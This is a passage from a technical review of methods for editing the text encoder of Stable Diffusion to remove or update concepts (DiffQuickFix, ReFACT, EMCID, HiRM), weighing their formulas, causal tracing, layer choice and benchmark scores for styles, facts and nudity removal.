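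A larger $\lambda$ also doesn't make a single edit more selective. In the example, the bystander moves 0.6 times as far as the edited key for any value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces the bystander's shift to 0.30 but completes only half of the edit.

Orgad and colleagues tested many values of $\lambda$ in TIME on a validation set of eight edits. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 10,000, generality fell from 67.8% to 49.3%, while specificity barely changed, from 65.4% to 66.5%. At 100,000, specificity reached 74.5%, but generality fell to 33.1%. TIME edits different matrices and uses several pairs for each edit, so these numbers do not carry over to DiffQuickFix, but they are consistent with $\lambda$ being a poor way to protect other prompts. Basu and colleagues do not report the value of $\lambda$ they used. That value would mean little without the length of the keys, because only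 the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\|k\|^2$ matters for a single pair.

How serious this is depends on how much real keys overlap. Each key in the first attention layer includes a contribution from the start token, which comes before every word, and this alone may make unrelated keys somewhat similar. But Basu and colleagues found that CLIP scores for other concepts were essentially unchanged after an edit, so the overlap may be much smaller than in the example.

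The formula could also protect bystanders, as $C$ does, if we added pairs that map a bystander's key $q$ to its present output $W'q$. Doing this for $(0.6,\,0.8)$ in the example, with $\lambda=0.1$, cuts its shift from 0.55 to 0.07, and the edited key still moves by 0.87. With pairs for a large sample of ordinary keys, the sum $\sum k_ik_i^\top$ would contain much the same information as $C$. Basu and colleagues describe only pairs for the concepts they want to change.

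### A value without a search

ReFACT's search tests each trial value by its effect on the encoder's final output. DiffQuickFix has no such test and relies on the assumption that if the first attention layer's output for "Gogh" is close to its output for "painting", the remaining layers will produce an encoding close to that of a prompt about a painting.

This makes the method simpler to use, because it needs no negative examples and no text for estimating $C$. Basu and colleagues call it data-free. The value may also be safer, because the layer already produces this vector for an ordinary word. An optimised vector can lie in regions that the later layers were not trained on.

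However, this method gives less control over the result. An image cannot serve as the target, since a photograph has no vector at this layer of the text encoder. The replacement's meaning must also be available very early, when each token has exchanged information with the others only once. This works for a single word like "painting", but a longer description might need several more layers before its last token represents the whole. ReFACT's search can in principle compensate, because it can use any value that produces the right meaning after the later layers. Basu and colleagues' success with people's names suggests that short phrases, at least, do not need such a search.

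### How fast it is

The abstract's claim of a thousandfold speed-up over fine-tuning looks overstated. In the conference version of the paper, Basu and colleagues report one second for DiffQuickFix and about 6 and 6.5 minutes for the two fine-tuning methods they compared it with, which makes it 360 to 390 times faster. Basu's slides give about 0.6 seconds per edit, which would make it 600 to 650 times faster.

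Either way, the difference matters in practice. A provider removing a thousand concepts one at a time would need about 17 minutes with DiffQuickFix, at one second each, and 100 hours with fine-tuning, at six minutes each. ReFACT takes up to two minutes per edit, which is proportionally much closer to fine-tuning than to DiffQuickFix.

Closed-form edits to the denoiser are about as fast. TIME takes around 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. LocoEdit, a later method from *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), applies the same kind of formula to a few selected cross-attention layers. Basu reports that it takes about 1.9 seconds.

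### Results for single edits

Basu and colleagues tested removal on five styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects (cats in general, Grumpy Cat, the animated fish Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). They compared DiffQuickFix with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with two methods from 2023, Concept Ablation and Concept Erasure, which both fine-tune the denoiser on material the model itself generated. The concepts and prompts came from the work on Concept Ablation, so the test was not tailored to DiffQuickFix.

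After each edit, Basu and colleagues generated images for prompts such as "a nemo in a fishbowl" and measured the CLIP score between each image and the name of the removed concept. DiffQuickFix brought the average score below that of the unedited model, to a level comparable with both fine-tuning methods. Their bar chart of these averages doesn't give exact values, so a more precise comparison is hard.

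All the listed prompts for Van Gogh contain his name, but they do not all give the same key. In "Van Gogh style painting of a tree", the name comes first, so the key is the same as for "Van Gogh" alone. In "Painting of a tree in the style of Van Gogh", the eight words before the name change the key. The style is also gone from the example images for prompts of this second kind, so the edit does not depend on an exact match with the edited key.

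For outdated facts, Basu and colleagues added five roles:

| Role | What the unedited model drew | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| President of the United States | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| British monarch | Queen Elizabeth | Charles |
| President of Brazil | Jair Bolsonaro | Lula da Silva |
| Vice President of the United States | A mix of US politicians | Kamala Harris |
| England's Test cricket captain | A random English cricketer | Ben Stokes |

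As mentioned earlier, these edits lowered the score against the wrong answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score against the right answer from 0.22 to 0.29. The rise is more convincing, because a broken image could lower the first score but would be unlikely to raise the second. For the last two roles, the model had no single wrong person to replace, so the edit had to add an answer. The test covered only five roles, compared with 90 edits in ReFACT's test set, and Basu and colleagues report no fine-tuning result for facts.

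### What the CLIP score leaves open

An average CLIP score does not show how many images still contain the old concept. Suppose an image with no trace of the former office-holder scores 0.22 and one that clearly shows him scores 0.28. An average of 0.23 could mean that the model still draws him in one image out of six, or that every image keeps a faint resemblance to him. A provider would want to know which of these failures it has. ReFACT's evaluation at least counts images one by one, although Gu and colleagues showed that its rule for counting a success is too lenient.

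The scale is also narrow. Before the edit, images of the wrong people already scored 0.22 against the right answers, perhaps because CLIP does not distinguish well between politicians in suits. Basu and colleagues ran into this problem in their causal tracing experiments, where images that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than images that did not. They had people judge the images for ten prompts per attribute and used these judgements to choose a cut-off. For the edits, they relied on average scores and example images.

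A low score after a removal is also hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Given the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the edited model might generate a house in a neutral style, a different subject, or a blur. All three would score low against "Van Gogh", but the user and the provider want only the first. A second score against the rest of the prompt, "a house", would distinguish the first case from the other two.

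CLIP measures how well an image matches an artist's name. A picture could score lower because it lost some of the painter's usual subjects, yet still copy his palette and brushwork, which an artist would object to. For well-known styles, a better test would be to ask people to pick the imitation out of a set of paintings.

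## Does locating a concept in the encoder show where to edit?

DiffQuickFix edits the first self-attention layer of the text encoder because causal tracing located concepts there. ReFACT edits a feed-forward layer in the second half of the encoder because that layer worked best in trials. Both edits work, which suggests that a concept doesn't have a single location or that an edit doesn't have to target it.

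### Tracing a concept through the encoder

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same caption. In the clean run, the model draws "airplane in the style of van gogh" as usual. In the corrupted run, Basu and colleagues add random noise to the input vectors of "van gogh", and the style disappears. In the restored run, they keep the noise but choose one of the encoder's 24 layers and replace its output at one token with the value from the clean run. If the style comes back, that output carried enough information to restore it, and they call that output a causal state.

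The test captions come from templates and cover four attributes:

| Attribute | Example | What varies | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | "photo of a vase in a room" | 24 objects, 7 places | 168 |
| Style | "airplane in the style of van gogh" | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | "a blue car" | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | "A giraffe eating" | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

Basu and colleagues also wrote captions about viewpoint and number, such as "5 bags in the room", but did not focus on them because the unedited model often gets these details wrong, in which case the clean run has no correct result for tracing to restore.

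There are tens of thousands of images, too many to inspect by hand, so Basu and colleagues judged most of them by CLIP score, which compares each restored image with the original caption. To set a cut-off, people looked at images for ten captions per attribute and marked which restored layers gave a faithful picture. Basu and colleagues kept the states that passed for all ten captions, averaged each state's CLIP scores, and used the lowest average as the cut-off for the full set.

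This procedure can understate the effect of layers that restore an image only partly. If the encoder had its own cut-off and only one of its states passed for all ten captions, that state's average became the cut-off every other layer had to match. A layer that restored the style in half of the images could then count as having no effect.

For all four attributes, only the encoder's first self-attention output at the last subject token made the images match the caption when Basu and colleagues restored it. Restoring later attention layers at the same token did not produce matching images. Their examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, show the same pattern.

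In the denoiser, many layers can restore the image, and which ones do so depends on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restores style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restores only actions. Most other cross-attention layers restore nothing, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention. They conclude that the denoiser is hard to edit in a targeted way. But TIME edits these same cross-attention layers, and Arad and colleagues measured its efficacy at 83% on TIME's own dataset. A layer can therefore fail the tracing test and still be useful for editing. In this case, the reason is probably that TIME changes all the cross-attention layers together, whereas tracing restores one at a time.

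### Why would only the first layer work?

The encoder's design suggests an explanation based on timing, which Basu and colleagues did not test. The end-of-sequence and padding tokens come after "van gogh" and can attend to it in every attention layer. By the second block, they already contain information from the noisy name, and repairing "gogh" does not remove it. Most of the 77 vectors that reach the denoiser come from these later positions, so a late repair at one token leaves most of them corrupted.

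A language model, by contrast, predicts the next word from the vector at the last position alone, so restoring that vector late enough always restores the prediction. No single late state in CLIP's encoder can do the same for an image.

The timing explanation fits the results for the later blocks, but it explains the first block less well. In the first block, the end-of-sequence token reads the noisy name in the same attention layer whose output Basu and colleagues restore, so even the successful repair comes after one corrupted reading. The block's feed-forward layer is a better test. No other token reads from "gogh" between the attention layer and the feed-forward layer, so a repair at either one comes equally early, yet only the repair at the attention layer restores the image.

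This difference may arise because restoring the attention output fixes more than restoring the feed-forward output. A clean attention output gives the following feed-forward layer a cleaner input, which improves both layers' contributions. A clean feed-forward output leaves the noisy attention output in place if it replaces only what the feed-forward layer adds. By the same reasoning, restoring several middle layers together might recover an image that restoring any one of them would not. Studies of language models usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, while Basu and colleagues restore one.

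ReFACT rules out the strictest version of the timing explanation, in which a late change at one token cannot reach the other tokens at all. Its search changes only one token, and even in the eleventh of the twelve blocks, that change moves the end-of-sequence vector to the target. A weaker version could still hold, in which a late layer's ordinary output is too small to outweigh the information already in the later tokens, but a vector designed to outweigh it can. Tracing restores only ordinary outputs, while ReFACT's published objective does not limit the size of the vector it searches for.

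### Two layer comparisons that disagree

Basu and colleagues also applied DiffQuickFix to each of the encoder's twelve self-attention layers, averaging the results over objects, styles and facts. Only the edit to the first layer clearly lowered the CLIP score against the old concept. Editing any of the other eleven left the images for Van Gogh and R2D2 prompts largely unchanged. Basu and colleagues take this as evidence that finding the causal state is particularly important for a targeted edit.

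Arad and colleagues ran a similar comparison for ReFACT and got a very different result. They edited the feed-forward layer in the first eleven of the twelve blocks, numbering the layers from 0, and scored the edits on the validation sets of TIME and RoAD. The F1 score in the table is their name for the geometric mean of generality and specificity.

| Edited layer | TIME efficacy | TIME F1 | RoAD F1 |
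|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.777 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.761 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.789 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.774 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.795 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.930 | 0.783 | 0.907 |
| 7 | 0.940 | 0.790 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.940 | 0.805 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 0.945 | 0.817 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.816 | 0.934 |

Editing works at every layer. On RoAD, efficacy was 100% in all layers except layer 10, where it was 99.6%. For comparison, the unedited model has an F1 of about 0.2 on the test sets. Layer 9 was chosen for TIME and layer 7 for RoAD by small margins, and RoAD's validation set contains only ten edits. Layer 7 is the best layer on RoAD but does worse than layer 2 on TIME.

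If an edit left the images unchanged, they would almost always fail the test, so lenient scoring does not explain why ReFACT succeeds in so many layers.

ReFACT's search for a new value is probably the main reason for the disagreement. By a late layer, earlier layers have already contributed to the painter's meaning and passed it to later tokens. A DiffQuickFix edit doesn't counteract that, whereas ReFACT's search can keep adjusting the vector until it overrides the old meaning. DiffQuickFix doesn't need this correction in the first layer, because the encoder computes almost everything about the name afterwards.

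The type of layer could matter too. Arad and colleagues chose feed-forward layers because earlier research describes them as storing knowledge and self-attention as passing and copying information. If that is right, the output of a late attention layer at "Gogh" may have little to do with the painter, and replacing it would change little. The two comparisons can't separate the effect of layer type from that of the searched value, because the methods differ in both. One could separate them by running ReFACT's search on the attention output of a middle block and using DiffQuickFix's simpler value in a feed-forward layer of the same block. If the search is what matters, the attention edit should work and the feed-forward edit should fail.

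The later edits may also have been incomplete. DiffQuickFix makes only part of its correction, and that part shrinks as the key gets shorter. With $\lambda=1$, for example, a key of length 3 would receive 90% of its correction, and a key of length 0.5 only 20%. If keys are shorter in the later attention layers, a $\lambda$ that suits the first layer would be too large for the later ones. ReFACT's exact formula avoids this problem. Basu and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted $\lambda$ for each layer.

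### The same dispute over language models

Causal tracing also led Meng and colleagues to edit a middle feed-forward layer with ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They tested whether ROME works better in the layers where tracing locates a particular fact.

They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it already got right, such as which country a university is in. For each fact, they measured how strongly each layer restored the right answer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

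Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variance probably comes from failures in the last layer tested. ROME's average score was above 96% in every other tested layer, which left little for tracing to explain there. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they replaced ROME with fine-tuning. They also tried erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely, which is closer to removing a concept from an image model.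 Across all the editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

They offer a hypothesis for why edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact in normal use, which may not be the best place to change it.

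ReFACT's layer comparison fits this account, since its edits succeed at every depth tried. The DiffQuickFix comparison seems to contradict it, because the only layer that passed the tracing test is also the only one where the edit works. But both results are averages over many concepts. Meng and colleagues had also compared averages, and the connection between tracing and editing disappeared when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. A similar check in the encoder would have little variation to compare, because tracing points to the same state for all four attributes and so gives no reason to edit one layer for Monet and another for R2D2.

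The agreement may also have a simpler explanation than the first layer storing the concept. A repair or an edit made there can take effect through all the later layers of the encoder. The same is true of the input vectors, which come one step earlier. Restoring them undoes the corruption completely, and He and colleagues change images by retraining them, yet the 768 numbers for the word "rose" can hardly contain what a rose looks like.

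Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. ReFACT and DiffQuickFix both edit at this token, so tracing has been a useful guide to which token to edit. The evidence against tracing concerns the choice of layer, and it comes from two language models and short factual prompts in English. Neither model has to supply a whole sequence of vectors to an image generator, as a text encoder does.

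### Emotions and the build-up of meaning

Some concepts seem easier to edit at particular layers of the encoder. Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to make doctors look happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or surprised by default. They chose doctors because that word tended to produce realistic people facing the camera, while portrait prompts produced images in many styles. For each layer and emotion, they generated 50 images, half of women and half of men, and measured how well the images matched the emotion. Editing lower layers had a stronger effect, whether the target was text or an image, although higher layers had worked better for most other edits.

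Arad and colleagues conclude that the lower layers encode more information about emotions. But as the experiments on GPT-J showed, a successful edit in one layer does not mean that the information was there before. Editing early may work better because an expression has to combine with the rest of the face, and an early edit leaves more layers in which this can happen. The result is still useful in practice, because a layer chosen on one kind of concept may be a poor choice for another. However, when ReFACT distorted people's faces, Arad and colleagues found that editing other layers helped only slightly or not at all.

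*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examined how meaning develops across the encoder. According to Lee, Kim and Hwang's summary in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), early layers produce a "bag of concepts", such as partial features of objects or styles, and the correct relationships and full meaning emerge only in the final layers. If so, the first attention layer is unlikely to hold a finished representation of Van Gogh's style. It would pass the tracing test because the later layers depend on its output to build one.

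If the early layers produce features that many concepts share, changing them could also damage unrelated images. Lee and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on removing nudity, using prompts from I2P, a benchmark for inappropriate images. They compared DiffQuickFix with a variant that trains the first block to turn its feed-forward output for the unwanted concept towards random directions. To check for damage, they generated images from 1,000 everyday captions and measured how well the images matched them.

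| Model | Images with detected nudity | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| DiffQuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| Trained variant | 0.75% | 0.187 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the early layers is not enough for removing an abstract concept like nudity, but their results show only that changing the first block removed nearly all the nudity while also damaging ordinary images. The random directions may have caused some of this damage, since they give the later layers inputs unlike any in their training. Nudity may also be an unusually difficult case, because Lee and colleagues found that DiffQuickFix preserved other concepts well when it removed styles and objects.

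In another comparison in the same paper, Lee and colleagues again trained only the first block, but set the random target for the attention output of the last block. Detected nudity was 2.47%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions recovered to 0.301. The same weights changed in both cases, so the damage depended mainly on where in the encoder they set the target. ReFACT similarly edits a middle layer but evaluates the value by the encoder's final output.

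Trying an edit at several layers takes no more images than tracing. Restoring each of the 24 layers at one token, for all 1,344 captions in the four categories, takes about 32,000 images at one image per caption. ReFACT's comparison on RoAD covers 11 layers, 10 edits, 11 prompts per edit and 25 seeds, or about 30,000 images. It directly measures how well the edits work, and also measures the harm to neighbouring prompts, which tracing doesn't.

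## How many concepts can be edited in one encoder?

A provider with a long list of artists' requests or outdated facts needs many edits to work together in the same weights. ReFACT can make them one after another, applying each edit to the matrix that the previous one produced. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits this way, alternating between entries from the TIME dataset and RoAD, and tried three orders. They measured efficacy, generality and specificity after every ten edits, and all three scores were only slightly lower than when each edit was made to a fresh model.

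Some edits weakened more than these averages suggest. An early edit that turned carnations into foxgloves weakened after 20 edits, when the model began to draw other flowers. But two of the first ten edits, which changed the British monarch from Queen Elizabeth to Charles and daffodils to blue daffodils, remained almost unchanged after the later edits.

DiffQuickFix puts all its pairs into one calculation. When Basu and colleagues removed their five styles and five objects together, the CLIP scores against the old concepts were about as low as after separate edits. They also removed the styles of 50 artists whom Stable Diffusion can imitate, all at once, and the CLIP score against the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. They checked neighbouring concepts only after single edits, so it is unclear how removing 50 styles affected the styles of other artists.

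### Edits in sequence and edits solved together

The formulas show why later edits can damage earlier ones. Suppose ReFACT first maps $k_1$ to $v_1$, giving the matrix $W_1$, and then maps $k_2$ to $v_2$. The second edit moves the output for $k_1$ by

$$(v_2-W_1k_2)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_2)^\top k_1}{(C^{-1}k_2)^\top k_2}$$

The first edit therefore stays exact only if this fraction is zero. $C$ does little to preserve that edit, because ReFACT does not add the edited keys to $C$.

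In the two-dimensional example, let the old matrix be the identity again and, for simplicity, let $C$ be the identity too. The first edit maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and the second maps $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(1,0)$. After both edits, the matrix maps the first key to $(0.6,\,0.16)$, which is closer to its original output than to the intended one. Solving for both pairs together, as DiffQuickFix does, gives a matrix that maps both keys correctly if $\lambda$ is close to zero, but the bystander $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ then moves more than twice as far as it does after the two separate edits.

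Editing concepts one after another would do no harm if each edit took account of the earlier ones. Least squares would give the same final matrix as a joint edit if each edited key were added to the set of protected keys, with the same weight as in the joint problem, and the keys and values stayed the same.

The matrix's input size also limits how many concepts can be edited. DiffQuickFix's output matrix takes inputs of 768 numbers, so in general it cannot map more than 768 keys exactly to chosen values. The feed-forward matrix that ReFACT edits takes inputs of 3,072 numbers, so its limit is four times as high. Unedited concepts will be affected well before either limit, since each additional key-value pair makes it harder to preserve the matrix's outputs for other keys.

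### EMCID's search for each value

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMCID, which searches for a value for each concept separately and then solves for all the concepts together. EMCID builds on MEMIT, a 2023 method by Meng and colleagues for making many edits in a language model.

Each edit has a source prompt $p$, such as "the US president", and a destination prompt $\hat p$, such as "Joe Biden". EMCID edits the same kind of matrix as ReFACT and chooses the key $k$ in the same way. The search then looks for an offset $\delta$ to add to the old value $W_0k$. One loss compares the end-of-sequence vectors of the two prompts:

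$$\mathcal L_{\text{txt}}=\|E_\delta(p)-E(\hat p)\|^2$$

Here $E_\delta(p)$ is the vector for the source prompt when the search adds $\delta$ at the last subject token. This loss has no negative examples, much like the plain objective that Arad and colleagues found less effective.

Xiong and colleagues add a second loss because similar text vectors do not guarantee similar images. They generate images from the destination prompt, add noise to them, and run the denoiser on the result with each prompt's text vectors in turn. The loss is the difference between the two noise predictions:

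$$\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb E_{x_t,t}\,\|\epsilon(x_t,c_\delta(p),t)-\epsilon(x_t,c(\hat p),t)\|^2$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is a noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction, and $c$ stands for all the text vectors. The search minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\text{txt}}$ in 200 gradient steps, which takes up to 92 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. This stage changes no weights, but the gradients pass through the denoiser, so EMCID loses much of the saving in computation that an encoder edit can offer.

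Adding the noise loss to the text loss helps little when the destination concept has a name. In a test with 100 edits, the text loss alone scored 0.513 for edit success, and both losses together scored 0.533, with almost the same damage to other concepts. The noise loss alone scored 0.518 and did clearly more damage.

The noise loss is more useful when the destination is hard to describe. The user can supply photographs, and the search compares the denoiser's prediction with the noise added to them. Xiong and colleagues used this to correct six kinds of object that Stable Diffusion could not draw properly. ReFACT can also work from images alone, through CLIP's image encoder, although Xiong and colleagues claim that earlier editing methods cannot.

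### Solving for all concepts at once

The second stage collects the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and their new values, $W_0k+\delta$, in $V_1$. The existing keys and values are $K_0$ and $V_0$. The new matrix should minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|WK_0-V_0\|^2+\alpha\,\|WK_1-V_1\|^2$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the edits count against the existing pairs. Setting the derivative to zero and assuming, as in the derivation of ReFACT, that $W_0$ already fits the existing pairs as well as possible gives

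$$W=W_0+\alpha\,(V_1-W_0K_1)K_1^\top\big[(1-\alpha)C_0+\alpha K_1K_1^\top\big]^{-1},\qquad C_0=K_0K_0^\top$$

If we divide the bracket by $\alpha$, EMCID's solution matches DiffQuickFix's except that it has $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}C_0$ in place of $\lambda I$. EMCID therefore protects common keys, as ReFACT does, and solves for many pairs together, as DiffQuickFix does. It estimates $C_0$ from image captions instead of Wikipedia.

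The scale of $C_0$ matters here, unlike in ReFACT's formula, because it determines how many existing keys are weighed against the edits. $C_0$ stays fixed while $K_1K_1^\top$ grows with every concept, so the edits gradually gain weight relative to the protection of existing keys unless one lowers $\alpha$. Xiong and colleagues normally set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the same solution as MEMIT. At 100 edits, a higher $\alpha$ made the edits stronger but damaged other concepts more.

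This stage takes under ten seconds for 300 concepts. A thousand searches of 92 seconds each would take about 26 hours on one GPU, but they are independent, so they can run in parallel. A provider could also store the offsets and, when a new request arrives, run one more search and solve again from the original weights.

### Spreading the change over eleven layers

EMCID changes the second feed-forward matrix in each of the encoder's first eleven blocks. These matrices contain about 26 million weights, which is a fifth of the encoder and about 2.6% of the whole model, a larger share than TIME changes. EMCID leaves the twelfth block unchanged because no attention layer follows its feed-forward layer, so a change there at the last subject token could not reach the end-of-sequence vector.

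EMCID edits the layers in order, from first to last. Xiong and colleagues give no formula for how much each layer contributes, but EMCID may follow MEMIT, which divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. With four layers, the first would make a quarter of the change, the second a third of the remainder, the third half of what is then left, and the last the rest.

Xiong and colleagues tested 100 edits on every possible range of layers. Editing more layers made the edits succeed more often but disturbed other concepts more, and the average of the two scores was best when all eleven layers were edited. Removing artists' styles took less editing, so for that task they edited only layers 7 to 10, counting from 0.

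Changing so many weights reduces performance on single edits. On RoAD, EMCID's specificity was 90.6%, compared with 96.4% for ReFACT, while its efficacy was similar. On the TIME dataset, its efficacy was also lower, at 81.6% compared with 92.1%.

### Scores up to 300 objects

To test edits to larger numbers of concepts, Xiong and colleagues built the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB). ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of tool. The team used ChatGPT to write prompts and kept 3,300, covering 666 classes, for which a standard image classifier recognised the intended object in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The main task is to change up to 300 classes, each into a different class that CLIP scores as similar.

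The scores are changes in the classifier's average probability. *Source2Dest* is the rise in the new class's probability when the prompt names the old class. *Holdout Delta* is the change in the correct class's probability for prompts about unedited classes, so a value near zero is best. These scores are stricter than using CLIP to pick which of two names fits a picture better, because a vague or broken picture gets a low probability for every class.

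EMCID's Source2Dest stayed high up to 300 edits, and the untouched classes lost relatively little. The baselines included TIME, UCE, ReFACT and ESD-x, a version of Concept Erasure that fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. Their success fell quickly as the number of edits grew. After 30 edits, models edited with ReFACT or ESD-x still generated the untouched classes well, but the edits no longer worked reliably.

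A second ICEB task corrects 140 less common names that Stable Diffusion misunderstands, such as "snowbird" for the bird better known as a junco. The table gives exact scores from three tests:

| Test | Method | Source2Dest | Holdout Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes | EMCID | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| 100 classes | EMCID | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| 140 names | EMCID | 0.57 on simple prompts, 0.35 on varied ones | −0.14 |
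| 140 names | UCE | −0.03 on simple prompts, −0.08 on varied ones | −0.75 |

EMCID already does some damage at 50 edits. With 140 names, it reduced the average probability of the untouched classes by at most a fifth, since UCE's loss of 0.75 means that this probability was at least 0.75 before the edits. General image quality suffered less under EMCID, with FID on everyday captions rising from 13.93 to 15.00. UCE raised it to 138.42, having practically destroyed the model.

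Solving for all edits together can't by itself explain EMCID's success, because UCE does that too. UCE protects only the concepts its user lists (200 ImageNet classes in this test), whereas EMCID estimates $C_0$ from a large set of captions. UCE's matrices also take only 768 numbers as input, which may leave less room for unrelated concepts.

The result for ReFACT seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' success with 90 edits. ICEB's stricter scoring probably explains much of the difference, and many entries in the TIME dataset require only a small change.

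### A thousand styles, and harder cases

In its largest test, EMCID removed the styles of up to 1,000 artists by mapping each name to "art". The tests stopped there, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) credits the method with over 1,000 edits. Xiong and colleagues measured the damage to other styles using 2,500 prompts for 500 other artists. EMCID preserved these styles slightly better than UCE below 100 removals and much better above 500. UCE had ruined the model by 500 removals, while EMCID hardly changed the scores on everyday captions even at 1,000.

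These measurements cover what survived the edits, but the evidence for the removal itself is a set of example images, so the share of the 1,000 styles that disappeared is unknown. Some artists also need more than one edit. Removing Van Gogh took his style out of images generated from prompts for several of his paintings, but *The Starry Night* needed a separate edit because Stable Diffusion had memorised it.

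Changing the balance of a concept is harder when many concepts are edited together. Xiong and colleagues used EMCID to try to make 37 professions show equal numbers of men and women, by mixing the values for, say, "male doctor" and "female doctor". They scored imbalance from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all one gender). EMCID reduced the score from 0.62 to 0.23 when they edited one profession at a time, but only to 0.33 when they edited all of them together. UCE reached 0.37 one at a time and 0.32 together, so EMCID's advantage disappeared in the joint edit.

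EMCID failed completely to remove nudity, because too many different phrases can lead to it. Xiong and colleagues therefore made 50 ICEB edits with EMCID and then used UCE on the denoiser to remove nudity. The combination removed 64% of the nude images, about as many as UCE alone, and Holdout Delta went from −0.11 to −0.15.

Gu and colleagues found that even two edits can be too many when one prompt names both edited roles. CLIP's causal attention may contribute, since the key for the second role also depends on the words that name the first. ICEB would not detect this problem because it scores one class per image.

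Nobody seems to have independently repeated EMCID's large tests or published a closed-form successor for the encoder in 2025 or 2026, although the literature is large enough that such work may exist. Lee and colleagues' 2026 encoder method trains the weights instead. For the denoiser, *ACE* (2025) describes MACE, which removes 100 concepts by combining a closed-form edit with fine-tuning for each concept. *Mosaic* (2026) cites a paper titled *Erasing thousands of concepts*, so 1,000 may no longer be the record for text-to-image models in general.

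## When is training the encoder better than a closed-form edit?

EMCID's failure to remove nudity points to a limit of closed-form edits. They change what a linear layer returns for chosen keys, so they may not affect a phrase with a very different key. They also can't directly target the encoder's final output, because the later attention and feed-forward layers are not linear, so no linear equation gives the weights that would produce the intended final vectors.

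ReFACT and EMCID partly avoid this problem by searching for a value that has the right effect at the end of the encoder. Training instead adjusts the weights until the final vectors are as intended. Its objective can cover many prompts, including some whose vectors should stay the same. However, training does not protect other concepts by default, as ReFACT's fine-tuning baseline showed.

### HiRM's two versions

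High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, trains only the encoder's first block but sets its goal at the last one. The first block has about seven million weights, twelve times as many as the matrix that DiffQuickFix changes. The objective for removing a concept is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-c\,g_t\big\|^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the last block's vector at token $t$, $g_t$ is the vector it should move towards, and $c$ is a scaling factor. In practice, $h_t$ is the output of the last self-attention layer, which gave the best balance in preliminary tests.

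The two versions of HiRM differ in $g_t$. HiRM-R uses a random direction for each token, with $c=500$, though values from 300 to 700 gave similar results. HiRM-S uses the unedited encoder's vectors for a replacement text, with $c=1$. The paper's standard example replaces "Van Gogh" with "Painting", but in the main tests Lee and colleagues used replacements such as "An image in photo style" for styles and "Elephant" for objects.

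No everyday word is an obvious replacement for nudity, so HiRM-S computes the difference between the vectors of paired prompts that differ only in whether they mention nudity. It then subtracts this difference from the vectors of the training prompt.

Training can cover many prompts, but HiRM uses very few. To remove Van Gogh's style, Lee and colleagues trained only on the words "Van Gogh", for 40 passes with HiRM-R or 30 with HiRM-S. For nudity, they used one prompt listing nine related terms. They didn't train on any prompts for concepts that should stay the same, so only the short training and the eleven frozen blocks protect those concepts.

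The random version may also harm other prompts in a way that the semantic version does not. As written, the sum includes the start token. Because attention is causal, that token's vector is the same for every prompt, so moving it towards a random direction changes what the denoiser receives for every prompt. In HiRM-S, the replacement text has the same start-token vector, so the objective does not move it. This may be one reason HiRM-S usually preserved other concepts better.

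### Styles and objects

Lee and colleagues tested concept removal on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects. The benchmark's procedure is to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its images, then apply each removal method to that model. A classifier checks the images generated from prompts that combine one of 51 styles with one of 20 objects.

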